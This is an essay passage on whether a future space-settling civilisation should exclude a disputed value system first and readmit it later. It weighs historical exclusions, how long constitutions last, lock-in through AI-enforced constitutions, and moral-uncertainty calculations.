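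Some value systems might even gain by waiting. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. A group that wanted to run simulated minds could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computation with the same energy by waiting over a trillion years, if nothing else limited its computers. Ord notes that hardware might fail long before it got that cold, and that other researchers have questioned the idea. But if it is even partly right, such a group should care much more about securing its galaxies soon than about using them soon.

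The harder problem is controlling the caretakers. A traveller who goes more than about 8.2 billion light-years from Earth can never return or even send a report home, and seven-eighths of the affectable universe is further away than that. The civilisation could send its verdict to those galaxies but would never learn whether anyone had obeyed or, if the verdict was to include the wilderness community, how the animals were doing.

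Sandberg concludes that good ground rules have to come before expansion, because nobody can enforce coordination over such distances. The civilisation could postpone its decision about the wilderness worlds, but before launch it would have to settle who would make that decision, how the caretakers would recognise a genuine message, and what they should do if none came. A mistake in those rules might be harder to correct than the exclusion they were meant to keep temporary.

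Dividing the galaxies on paper would not require sending machines, and 80,000 Hours thinks agreeing in advance on how to allocate property is more promising than delay alone. But people can make such agreements quickly and badly. *carving up the future* gives the example of Spain and Portugal, which agreed to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493. They had no maps, and Columbus insisted that he had been to Asia. Their treaty exempted land that already had a Christian ruler, so they decided whose claims counted before they knew who lived there. If people divide the galaxies hastily, they could leave out the wilderness community in the same way, or include it without asking what would live on its planets.

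An expiry date on the first agreement could limit the damage. Forethought suggests that major new laws should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years, and cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began renegotiating after five years and had permanent ones four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

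This could work well for claims on paper, but it would work less well for settlers in fast ships, who could be almost 20 light-years away when the first agreement ran out. The civilisation would then have to persuade them to give up what they had set out to take.

### People who cannot wait

If its share were delayed by two centuries, the wilderness community would lose only about eight of its 200 million galaxies, but the share would come too late for its present members. Even a ten-year wait would take up a quarter of the remaining life of a member with forty years left, while reducing the community's share by only two billionths.

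Bostrom discusses this difference in the same essay where he argues for putting safety before speed. He considers a utilitarian who has obligations only to people who exist now or will exist whatever she does. If people now alive have some chance of surviving to enjoy the settlement of space, she cannot simply choose the safest course, because they would die of old age first if that course were slow.

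In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to that standpoint to consider AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and finds that existing people should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. He stresses that he has left out considerations that would matter to an overall judgement.

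An elderly member of the community could similarly argue that a quick, fallible inquiry is better for her than a careful one that ends after her death. But a patient who chooses surgery takes the main risk himself. If the community receives its planets after a careless inquiry, the animals bear most of the risk, and they gain nothing from its members living long enough to watch.

The wait might be shorter than 10,000 years. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that people should reflect before they spread across the cosmos, but accepts that they will not stop progress for a thousand years to do it. It suggests they may not need to, because AI systems could soon do enormous amounts of intellectual work. AI might then produce the moral arguments within a lifetime, but it would not make a forest grow faster. If the doubt is about whether wild worlds suffer famines after many centuries, the value system's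 members could still die before the answer arrived.

People who expect to die soon may reasonably care less about distant benefits. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), which Sandberg wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, argues that a mature civilisation would have little reason to value the far future less than the present, because it could expect to be there, but that its short-lived members might feel differently. Even at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a benefit that arrives after 10,000 years is worth less than one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today. The delay would matter little to a civilisation that doesn't discount at all.

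The same paper points out that remote benefits become more attractive to an observer who can pause until they arrive. If the community's members could survive as stored minds, a wait of 10,000 years might feel like an instant to them, and they would lose little more than the 400 galaxies. Those who refused storage, or did not trust the civilisation to wake them, would die without ever planting a forest.

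## Do mistaken exclusions get reversed in practice?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the civilisation readmits the wilderness community once it learns that the worlds would be good, but people don't always correct their mistakes so readily. If the civilisation would readmit the community only with probability *t*, waiting is worth 8*t*, which beats the 2.2 from an irrevocable share only if *t* is above 27.5%. That threshold may be harder to meet than it sounds, because excluding a group often changes who later decides about it and what those people want.

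### How exclusions become entrenched

In February 1959, Switzerland held a referendum on whether women could vote in national elections. Only men could take part, and about two-thirds voted no. In another men-only referendum twelve years later, about two-thirds voted yes. The men of one canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, kept refusing women a vote in cantonal affairs until the Federal Supreme Court overruled them in 1990.

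Voters who dislike a law can usually elect someone who will repeal it. But if politicians have shut their opponents out of elections, the people who would have to let them back in benefit from keeping them out. The legal scholar John Hart Ely built a theory of judicial review around this problem in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought judges should concentrate on such cases and leave most other disputes to elected legislatures.

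In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could have promised to share their wealth instead, but they would have had little reason to keep the promise once the unrest died down. With the vote, poorer people could enforce the promise themselves. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, passed amid riots, raised the electorate from about 500,000 to about 800,000, which was still only one adult man in seven.

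If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, readmission may depend more on how much trouble a group can cause than on whether excluding it was a mistake. The wilderness community has few members and no planets, so it can cause little trouble.

Other people also come to depend on what the excluded group has lost. Henry VIII closed roughly 800 English religious houses between 1536 and 1540, and the Crown sold much of their land. When his daughter Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, the new landowners in Parliament refused to accept the Pope's authority again until his representative agreed that they could keep what they had bought. Only a handful of religious houses reopened. The Catholic Church in England had its texts, its followers and the queen's support, but it could not recover most of its resources.

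Readmission may become harder to negotiate even if nobody has touched the planets. Forethought points out that the same bargaining procedure can give different results at different times. Someone who wants a comfortable house and good health gains little from a distant galaxy, so today she might give one up for almost nothing. Once she is rich enough to have the house and the health, she may care mostly about things she can always use more of, and then she will want the galaxy too. The community might therefore find its neighbours much less generous after they settle space than before.

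Finally, children grow up with the exclusion and learn to approve of it. As the Mormon example suggested, people may come to dislike a practice because their ancestors had to give it up. The people who later judge the exclusion are then less able to hear from the excluded group, have more to lose by readmitting it, and are less inclined to think the exclusion was a mistake.

### An option in the wrong hands

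A more general objection to relying on later judges comes from a debate about human extinction. Some people argue that we should prevent extinction even if we are unsure that the future will be good, because our descendants can choose extinction later, whereas nobody can bring humanity back. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that people in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the wish to end it, because a future in which they had both would be unlikely to be so terrible.

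Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same point in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. Lukas Gloor, quoted in the first essay, complains that the option helps "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". He still thinks it has some value, because even careful, well-meaning people may learn something that changes their plans.

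The original objection is to trusting a revocable inclusion, which means letting civilisation continue because somebody could stop it later. The objection also applies to excluding first. A civilisation that excludes the wilderness community after an honest inquiry probably makes few mistakes and corrects most of them, while one that excludes it out of contempt makes more and is less likely to look for them.

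Suppose there are 50 careful civilisations and 50 contemptuous ones, each judging a value system that deserves a share. The careful ones wrongly exclude it 10% of the time and correct 90% of those mistakes. The contemptuous ones exclude it 90% of the time and correct 10%. The average correction rate across civilisations is 50%. But the contemptuous civilisations make 45 of the 50 mistakes, so only 9 of the 50 are corrected, or 18%. In the wilderness example, waiting is worth 4 if *t* is 50% but only 1.44 if *t* is 18%, which is less than an irrevocable share is worth.

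A commenter on the essay adds that keeping options open works best for a single person who trusts her later self. Humanity is a different agent from any of us and may use its options in ways we would hate. The commenter imagines machines that want to turn everything into paperclips. They delay the project for a long period of reflection, but only to decide whether the paperclips should be green or blue. A civilisation could similarly spend a thousand years studying how best to use the empty planets without asking whether the wilderness community should have had them.

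### Some real exclusions

On 17 August 1956, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (1956) banned the Communist Party of Germany (KPD), confiscated its assets and forbade anyone to set up a substitute. According to taz's *70 Jahre KPD-Urteil*, police closed about 200 party offices and arrested 33 leading members. The party's share of the vote had already fallen from 5.7% in 1949 to 2.2% in 1953, and an article in Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte (1969) describes it as a political corpse by the time of the ban.

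Communists kept asking for readmission, and in 1968 they were able to found a new party, the DKP. But Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *60 Jahre KPD Verbot* points out that the KPD itself was never made legal again. This arrangement angered the jurist Helmut Ridder, as Sopos recounts. Because no court had reviewed and lifted the old ruling, the authorities could still outlaw the DKP as the KPD's successor whenever they chose. Ridder saw the arrangement as a prelude to the following years, when the state kept many suspected radicals out of public jobs. Communists could stand for election again 12 years after the ban, but it still has not been formally reversed after 70 years.

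Whether the ban was a mistake is disputed. Albrecht's *Verfassungswidrig* reviews a book by the historian Josef Foschepoth, who argues that the government and the court secretly coordinated the case against the party and that the whole procedure was unconstitutional. The court relied on the KPD's aim of a dictatorship of the proletariat. Someone could accept Foschepoth's account of the trial and still think a fair trial would have ended the same way. The case shows how long an exclusion can last, but a permanent exclusion is a failure only if the exclusion was wrong.

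The same court had banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party (SRP) in 1952, and few people would want that reversed. The German parliament's research service describes the aftermath in *Nachfolgeorganisationen von SRP und KPD nach den Verbotsurteilen des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2013). Officials in Lower Saxony kept 61 local groups out of an election that November because so many former SRP members were standing for them. But they could not stop former members from standing for established parties. Those parties wanted the SRP's 366,790 voters, so they recruited some of its politicians and adopted some of its positions. An excluded view may therefore keep influencing decisions if its supporters can still vote.

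The Catholic Church took much longer to change its mind about Copernicus. In 1616 the body in charge of the Index, the Church's list of forbidden books, suspended his book on the Earth's motion until it was corrected. The corrections, published four years later, mostly changed the text to present the theory as only a method of calculation. The Church dropped its general ban on books that taught the Earth's motion in 1758, but Copernicus's own book was not removed from the Index until the 1835 edition. By then astronomers had agreed with him for well over a century. The Index lost its legal force in 1966.

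Astronomers outside Rome's authority did not have to wait for it to lift the suspension of Copernicus's book. A new edition appeared in Amsterdam in 1617, a year after the suspension. Norway's constitution of 1814 barred Jews from the country, and there too the people who pressed for change were outside the excluded group. The poet Henrik Wergeland, who was not Jewish, campaigned against the clause until his death in 1845, and parliament repealed it in 1851.

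| Excluded | Began | Ended | Years | Who could still press the case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Copernicus's uncorrected book, from lawful Catholic reading | 1616 | 1835 | 219 | Astronomers and printers elsewhere |
| Women, from Swiss national elections | 1848 | 1971 | 123 | Women campaigners; sympathetic men with votes |
| Jews, from Norway under its constitution | 1814 | 1851 | 37 | Norwegian Christians |
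| Communists, from West German elections | 1956 | 1968, but the KPD ban stands | 12 | Former members; governments abroad |

In all four cases, somebody who wanted the exclusion to end could still argue for that, and often lived where the excluders had no power. If a single government controlled every star system, the wilderness community might be unable to argue its case and have nowhere to live outside that government's control.

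These cases are also a biased sample. One reason we remember exclusions that ended is that the people who returned, or their allies, wrote about them. A group that disappeared may have left nobody to say that excluding it was wrong. Suppose rulers wrongly exclude 100 groups, of which 60 vanish and are forgotten, and 30 of the other 40 eventually return. A historian would find that 75% of the mistakes she knew about had been corrected, when the real figure was 30%. People are also more likely to call an exclusion a mistake after they have reversed it, which further raises the apparent rate of correction.

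### Do rules written to last do so?

The record of constitutions has less of this bias, because historians can count the ones that failed as well as the ones that survived. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identified 792 new constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. They lasted 17 years on average, with regional averages of 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Half had ended by age 18, and survival estimates suggest that only 19% would reach 50.

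If a constitution contained the exclusion, the wilderness community might have to wait only a generation for a new one, but the new one could contain the same clause. Elkins and his co-authors compared texts on 92 attributes and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced, compared with 0.98 between amended constitutions and their earlier versions. New constitutions therefore make much bigger changes than amendments do, but they also keep a good deal.

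Governments do not usually replace a constitution to correct a moral mistake. Elkins and his colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows, often during a war or other crisis. Such a leader might readmit the community, or might remove the court that was protecting its planets.

Some evidence suggests that constitutions become harder to replace with age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), which draws on a later book by the same three authors, reports that the risk of replacement peaks at around age 15 and then falls by about a quarter by age 50. This entrenchment is fairly weak, since at the age-50 rate of about 2% a year, half of the surviving constitutions would be replaced after another 35 years.

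Long-lived constitutions may have survived partly because people could change them. The Local reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years. Norway's has lasted 200, which Ginsburg and Melton attribute largely to how easy it is to amend. The constitution's clause against Jews has since been removed.

### What could make an exclusion permanent?

This record may be a poor guide to the far future. In his essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* for Forethought, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly at first but always ends up in one slot. He thinks values have changed so much partly because rulers die, cannot fully control what their successors believe, and face rivals. New technology might remove all three limits.

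One way to do this would be a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence. Suppose a single power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. In MacAskill's account, it would:

1. train an AI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AI's goal;
2. give the AI control of the police and the army, or make their machines obey the constitution;
3. store copies of the AI in many places;
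4. reload an original copy from time to time, to check that the AIs now in charge have not drifted from their purpose.

He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Judges have often changed the effect of an old constitution by reinterpreting it. Under this system, an exclusion clause would keep the meaning its writers intended, no matter how embarrassing their descendants found it. Rival countries could also bind each other with treaties enforced in the same way.

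Immortality would end the changes that come when one generation replaces another. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even a much kinder ruler who never died might never reconsider the wilderness community. MacAskill also mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views take over. Moral progress may work the same way.

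Rulers who did die could still design their successors. MacAskill argues that most future minds will probably be AI systems, and that their makers will choose those systems' preferences. People may also be able to choose their children's preferences. A regime would then not need to suppress sympathy for an excluded view, because nobody would feel any. People might even alter themselves, and MacAskill thinks there could be strong social pressure to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views that their community finds unpalatable. Someone who had done this could read the best evidence in favour of wild worlds and still be disgusted by them.

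Settling space could have a similar effect without anyone trying to control values, if the first groups to claim star systems can hold them indefinitely. MacAskill adds that the initial division would favour the most powerful groups if systems went to whoever claimed them first, and the richest if they were auctioned. An excluded value system is unlikely to do well in either case.

Rulers can start without any of these powers. MacAskill describes a *lock-in escape velocity*, in which each period of secure power gives rulers time to secure a longer one. They might hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40.

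Suppose the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in the first decade, and each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries half the risk. Ten periods last 10,230 years, and the rulers would have about an 81% chance of surviving them all. If the risk had stayed at 10% per decade, they would have had only a 35% chance of lasting a century.

MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. His argument depends on AI being able to do essentially everything people can, on engineers being able to give it stable goals, and on somebody wanting to use it this way. Even so, he expects the variance in the values the future might have to fall by about a third this century. He also observes that lock-in can happen even when change remains possible. The people in power might always be free to readmit the community but never do it.

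Democracy would not necessarily prevent this. If a majority bans something only a minority values, the majority loses almost nothing and has little reason to revisit the ban. Forethought notes that some views are easy to satisfy, and that a small fraction of all resources could satisfy many of them almost completely. If the wilderness community would be content with a thousand worlds, excluding it for ever might deprive its members of a great deal while benefiting everyone else very little.

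### Wrongful inclusions entrench too

A defender of excluding first can reply that mistaken inclusions are just as hard to reverse, and perhaps harder, because a group with a share can use it to keep that share. American slaveholders had this advantage because the Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, although enslaved people couldn't vote. In 1793 this gave the slave states 47 of 105 seats, instead of the 33 or so they would have had if only free people were counted. Slavery therefore increased the power of the people who wanted it to continue, and it took a civil war to end it.

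Size can protect an included group even without a special rule. The newspaper taz contrasts the tiny KPD with the AfD, a right-wing German party that some people now want to ban. The AfD was polling at 28% in August 2026, ahead of every other party, and taz expects far less public acceptance of a ban than there was for the KPD ban in 1956. In 2017, however, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to ban the far-right NPD because it was too insignificant to be a danger. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger may find that the party has become too popular to exclude.

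The beings that a value system creates may have claims of their own. Suppose the civilisation decides after a century that the wilderness worlds are dreadful. It can't simply switch them off, because billions of animals live there, and many would be worse off dead than fed and treated. It could stop the animals breeding and care for the living ones, but this would take many years and might require more resources than the original seeding. If the community had created people who valued their way of life, even stopping them from having children would seriously wrong them. An exclusion creates no such beings, so ending one doesn't require anyone to die or remain childless.

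But inclusion gives little protection to a group that stays weak. After the American Civil War, black men in the South gained the vote, and many held office. Southern states then reversed this inclusion with poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. In Louisiana, the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, and most of the state's black citizens could not vote until the 1960s.

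Which mistake lasts longer depends on what a share lets its holders do. Mistaken inclusion is likely to be harder to reverse if a value system would create many beings, defend its territory or grow quickly. The temple builders would do none of these things. If their temples turned out to be worthless, the civilisation could stop them building more without anyone having to die. But if the civilisation excluded them and someone else settled their moon, it might never get the moon back.

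### Expiry dates, reviews and defaults

The civilisation could try to keep mistaken exclusions from lasting by giving every exclusion an expiry date. Jefferson wanted constitutions, as well as ordinary laws, to expire after 19 years. His reason, according to the University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007), was that the dead should not rule the living. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of all constitutions last longer than that. But they mostly ended through politics or force, without the orderly review that Jefferson had in mind.

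Presidential term limits are the closest thing to an expiry date that ambitious people have strong reasons to break. Elkins and colleagues describe several presidents who got around them. Getúlio Vargas, who could not stand for re-election in Brazil in 1938, threw out the constitution in 1937 and wrote another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela also replaced their constitutions and extended the presidential term. Presidents in Argentina and Colombia got their limits relaxed by amendment. Mexico's one-term limit has held since 1917, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to the constitution's enormous legitimacy. An expiry date seems to work when enough people would be outraged to see it ignored. Ignoring the expiry date on a popular exclusion would probably outrage few people.

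Legislators may also renew a measure or remove its expiry date. The United States Congress wrote 16 parts of the Patriot Act, its surveillance law of 2001, to lapse at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It gave the power to demand business records a new expiry date, then renewed that power repeatedly until it lapsed in 2020. Compulsory reviews can also leave existing rules in place. New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. In 2017 more than four-fifths of those who answered said no. They may have been right, but a review can't correct much if the reviewers are content with the existing rules.

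Mistaken exclusions would be easier to reverse if keeping them required a supermajority. In 1842 the Norwegian parliament voted 51 to 43 to admit Jews, but the constitution required two-thirds, so the ban survived for another nine years. If keeping the ban had required two-thirds, the ban would have ended that day. The same rule would also protect very bad value systems, since a little over a third of the votes would be enough to let them in.

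The civilisation also has to choose what happens if nobody acts. Suppose that in the wilderness example there is a 35% chance that later generations neglect the question, and that otherwise they learn the truth and follow it. If neglect means continued exclusion, waiting is worth 0.65 × 8 = 5.2. If neglect means readmission, waiting is worth 5.2 + 0.35 × 2 = 5.9, because including the community without learning anything is worth 2 in the second period. Readmission is the better default, but only because the civilisation is 80% confident that the worlds would be good. Below 75%, exclusion is the better default. The temple builders could return automatically after a few years, while people who wanted to build a hell should have to win a vote first.

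Reviews also need to start early. If power grows in the way MacAskill describes, rulers might be able to skip a first review scheduled 500 years away. The same AI that could enforce an exclusion could enforce a review, by treating the exclusion as void after a certain date unless a properly chosen panel had renewed it. But it could not make the panel open-minded. If the rulers had designed every possible member to find wild worlds disgusting, the panel would renew the exclusion each time. A ban on designing or altering people in this way might help the wilderness community more than any expiry date, especially if the community could choose some of the panel itself.

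## Under which moral views and numbers is excluding first the better policy?

Mistaken exclusions and mistaken inclusions can both last, even if one of them is reversible in principle. To choose between the policies, the civilisation therefore has to compare how much of each mistake later generations would actually correct and how much harm each would do in the meantime.

### Combining the risks

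The comparison needs eight quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the value system deserves a share.
- *B* is the good its share would do if it deserves one, and *H* is the harm the share would do if it doesn't.
- *L* is the chance that later generations recognise a wrongful exclusion, *r* is the chance that they then lift it, and *s* is the fraction of the share that is still usable.
- *e* is the fraction of the harm that the civilisation averts by ending a wrongful inclusion.
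- *f* is the chance that it excludes a bad value system now but admits it later.

Suppose the civilisation excludes first. If the value system deserved a share, it eventually gets back *LrsB* on average, so the loss is *B*(1 − *Lrs*). If it didn't deserve one, later generations may still let it in, at an average cost of *fH*. The expected loss from excluding first is therefore

*pB*(1 − *Lrs*) + (1 − *p*)*fH*.

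If the civilisation includes the value system now, it loses something only if that was a mistake, and it can avert a fraction *e* of the harm. The expected loss is

(1 − *p*)*H*(1 − *e*).

Excluding first is better if its expected loss is smaller, which is the case when

(1 − *p*)*H*(1 − *e* − *f*) > *pB*(1 − *Lrs*).

As long as *e* + *f* is less than 1, we can rewrite this as a condition on how bad the harm is compared with the benefit:

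*H*/*B* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *Lrs*)/(1 − *e* − *f*)].

The first bracket gives the odds that the value system deserves a share. A civilisation that could never change its mind would use these odds alone, so at 80% confidence it would exclude only if the harm were more than four times the benefit. The second bracket adjusts for later decisions. Reversibility strengthens the case for exclusion if and only if this bracket is less than 1, which means *Lrs* is greater than *e* + *f*. In the two-period example with a revocable share, *Lrs* and *e* were both 10/11 and *f* was 0, so reversibility favoured neither policy.

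Now take two cases, both with *p* at 0.8:

| | *L* | *r* | *s* | *e* | *f* | Excluding first is better if *H*/*B* exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Case one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| Case two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.5 |

In case one, later generations are good at correcting exclusions but nobody can end a share, so the civilisation should exclude first even if the possible harm is slightly smaller than the possible benefit. In case two, later generations correct only a quarter of wrongful exclusions, while ending a wrongful inclusion averts half its harm. Excluding first is then better only if the possible harm is at least 7.5 times the possible benefit, almost twice the ratio the civilisation would require if it could never revisit either decision. Reversibility is therefore a reason to include in this case.

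### Which inputs matter most?

The next table changes one input at a time and shows the new threshold for *H*/*B*.

| Change | Case one | Case two |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.84 | 7.5 |
| Confidence (*p*) rises to 0.95 | 4.0 | 36 |
| Ending an inclusion averts 80% of the harm (*e* = 0.8) | 7.6 | 30 |
| Others take the whole share (*s* = 0) | 4.4 | 10 |
| Later generations admit 30% of bad value systems (*f* = 0.3) | 1.1 | 15 |

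Confidence matters a great deal because it enters the calculation as odds, which rise from 4 to 19 as *p* goes from 0.8 to 0.95. The ease of ending an inclusion matters just as much in case one, where it multiplies the threshold by nine. Keeping the share available matters most when everything else about revival works well. In case one, losing the share makes the threshold about five times higher, but in case two the community would probably not have got its planets back anyway. Cosmic expansion removes only two millionths of a share in 10,000 years, which would not change any figure in the table.

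The inputs are not independent. More generous later judges would readmit more deserving value systems, which raises *r*, but they would also admit more bad ones, which raises *f*. If they admit a fraction of the bad ones equal to *Lrs*, and nobody can end a share, the second bracket equals 1 and waiting has gained nothing. The civilisation therefore needs judges who can tell deserving value systems from bad ones.

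The inequality also leaves things out, and they don't all favour the same policy. It assumes that nobody ends a bad share granted after a wait. If later generations could end such a share as effectively as one granted early, we should replace 1 − *e* − *f* with (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*), and the threshold in case two would fall from 7.5 to 6.7. It also assumes that a deserving value system keeps its share. If there were a 20% chance that someone would wrongly end the share halfway through, that threshold would fall to 6.5 instead. But the inequality also omits what people learn from inclusion, which favours including, and small trials, which may do better than either policy.

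It also doesn't count threats between value systems. If a value system might use its share for extortion, *H* should include the resources it would extort and any suffering it would cause by carrying out a threat.

### Adding happiness and suffering

People who agree about all the facts can still put different numbers into the inequality. A symmetrical utilitarian, for example, gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering. If a share could produce as much happiness as suffering, her *H*/*B* is 1. She would exclude first in case one, but only narrowly, since she would include at any confidence above about 83%. In case two she would include. A ratio of 3, as in the wilderness example, would not change either decision.

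Someone who gives extra weight to suffering multiplies *H* by that weight. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a tentative personal estimate that a person who takes moral uncertainty into account should weight bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as heavily as goods such as happiness. If the amounts of good and bad are equal, *H*/*B* is between 4 and 10. Every ratio in that range exceeds the threshold for exclusion in case one. The threshold in case two is 7.5, so two people who accept the estimate could disagree about the wilderness community if one uses a weight of 6 and the other uses 9.

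If someone believes that no happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, *p* changes as well. The civilisation may be 80% confident that happiness would exceed suffering on the wild worlds, but it can hardly be confident that no animal there would ever starve in agony. So for this person *p* is close to zero, and she would exclude the community in both cases. She might still include the temple builders, because their temples are made of stone, which doesn't suffer.

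### If value has a ceiling

These calculations assume that twice as much happiness is twice as good, however much there is already. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, calls such views *linear*. A *common-sense utopia* is a society like ours without its most obvious flaws, confined to the solar system. Linear views have the strange consequence that a guarantee of this utopia is worth far less than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the reachable universe and a 99.999% chance of extinction.

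One way to avoid this result is to hold that value is *bounded*, meaning that it can't rise above some ceiling, however much good there is. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, very little changes. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that anything we add is a tiny share of the total, and over such a small range value rises almost in proportion to the good we add. The ceiling makes a practical difference only if it applies to what our own civilisation contributes and is low enough for us to get near it.

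Forethought then distinguishes two ways of applying the ceiling. On a *joint* view, we subtract all the bads from all the goods and apply the ceiling to the result. On a *separate* view, we apply a ceiling to the goods and a floor to the bads, and then add the two.

Suppose that a quantity *x* of good counts as *x*/(1 + *x*), which gets closer to 1 as *x* grows, and that bads count in the same way with a minus sign. Compare a mixed future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a pure future with 5 units of good and no bad. On the joint view, the mixed future has a net 9 units of good, worth 9/10, so it is better than the pure one, which is worth 5/6. On the separate view, the mixed future is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, less than half the value of the pure one.

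This difference matters a lot for the wilderness community. Suppose the rest of the civilisation produces 10 units of good, and the community's worlds would add either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of bad:

| How value adds up | *H*/*B* | Case one (0.84) | Case two (7.5) |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 1 | Exclude | Include |
| Bounded, joint | 1.2 | Exclude | Include |
| Bounded, separate; no bads elsewhere | 66 | Exclude | Exclude |
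| Bounded, separate; 10 units of bad elsewhere | 1 | Exclude | Include |
| Ceiling on goods, no floor on bads, separate | 132 | Exclude | Exclude |

On the joint view, good and bad worlds raise or lower the same total, so *H*/*B* stays near 1. On the separate view with no bads elsewhere, another good world adds less than 0.01 because goods are near their upper limit, while the first bad world subtracts 0.5. This reason for exclusion gets stronger as the rest of the future gets better. If everyone else produced 100 units of good instead of 10, *H*/*B* would be more than 5,000.

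In Forethought's cosmic version, a common-sense utopia achieves at least half the maximum possible value, and bads count as much as equal goods. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could then lose half the achievable value if a single star system were as bad as the utopia is good. Nobody expects the wilderness community's planets to contain such concentrated bads, but the community wants many star systems.

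The fourth row of the table gives a reason to doubt that bads have a floor. Somebody who thinks they do might accept an enormous amount of extra suffering for a little extra happiness, just as the thousandth vole's pain hardly counted because 999 others were suffering. Removing the floor gives the last row, where the case for exclusion is strongest. Forethought considers the view in that row perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view.

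The joint view has a different problem, which the essay calls *scale tipping*. Suppose millions of galaxies contain goods and bads that cancel exactly. On this view, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would take the future from no better than extinction to mostly great. The civilisation's decision about one small community could therefore determine almost the whole value of the future, but only if everything else happened to balance.

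Another objection to all views with a ceiling on our own contribution is that they can rank one option above a second even when the second gives the universe as a whole a better spread of possible outcomes. So a civilisation shouldn't exclude the community just because one bounded view gives a ratio of 132, but it may not be sure enough to ignore that view either.

### Letting the stakes decide

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends treating uncertainty about which moral theory is right in the same way as uncertainty about the weather. A theory's *choiceworthiness* score for an option measures how strong our reasons for choosing it would be if the theory were true. For each option, we multiply each theory's score by our *credence* in the theory, meaning how likely we think it is to be true, and add the results. The sum is the option's *expected choiceworthiness*,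 and the best option is the one with the highest sum.

Suppose the civilisation is in case two. With *p* and the other inputs fixed, the advantage of excluding first is 0.08*H* − 0.6*B*. For a symmetrical utilitarian with *H* and *B* both at 1, this is −0.52, so she would include. Now consider a view on which suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness. If *B* is still 1, *H* is 100, and the advantage of excluding first is 7.4. A civilisation with 90% credence in symmetrical utilitarianism and 10% in the suffering-focused view would get

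0.9 × (−0.52) + 0.1 × 7.4 = 0.27,

so it would exclude first, although it is 90% confident in a view that favours inclusion. It would do so at any credence above about 7% in the suffering-focused view. If suffering counted 10,000 times as much as happiness, a credence of less than a tenth of a percent would be enough.

This is the problem of *fanaticism*. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure that utilitarianism is true, but has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The infinite wrong outweighs the ten lives, however small his credence in that theory. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, so the method can't rank his two options.

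The main reply is that infinite stakes also cause trouble for decisions under ordinary factual uncertainty, and that whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Another reply questions how Doug compares the theories. He assumed that both attach the same importance to saving a life. He could instead assume that they attach the same importance to not lying. Saving a life would then matter only infinitesimally to the absolutist, and the absolutist's reasons would no longer overwhelm the utilitarian's.

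The wilderness example shows how much this choice matters. The calculation above assumed that the two views agree about the value of happiness and that the suffering-focused view makes suffering worse. But perhaps they agree about suffering, and the suffering-focused view makes happiness less valuable:

| What the two views agree on | *B* and *H* on the suffering-focused view | Credence in it needed to exclude first |
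|---|---|---:|
| The value of happiness | 1 and 100 | 7% |
| The badness of suffering | 0.01 and 1 | 88% |

Both rows describe the same exchange rate between happiness and suffering, and nobody who held only the suffering-focused view would care which one we used. But a civilisation with a credence of 10% would exclude the community using the first row and include it using the second.

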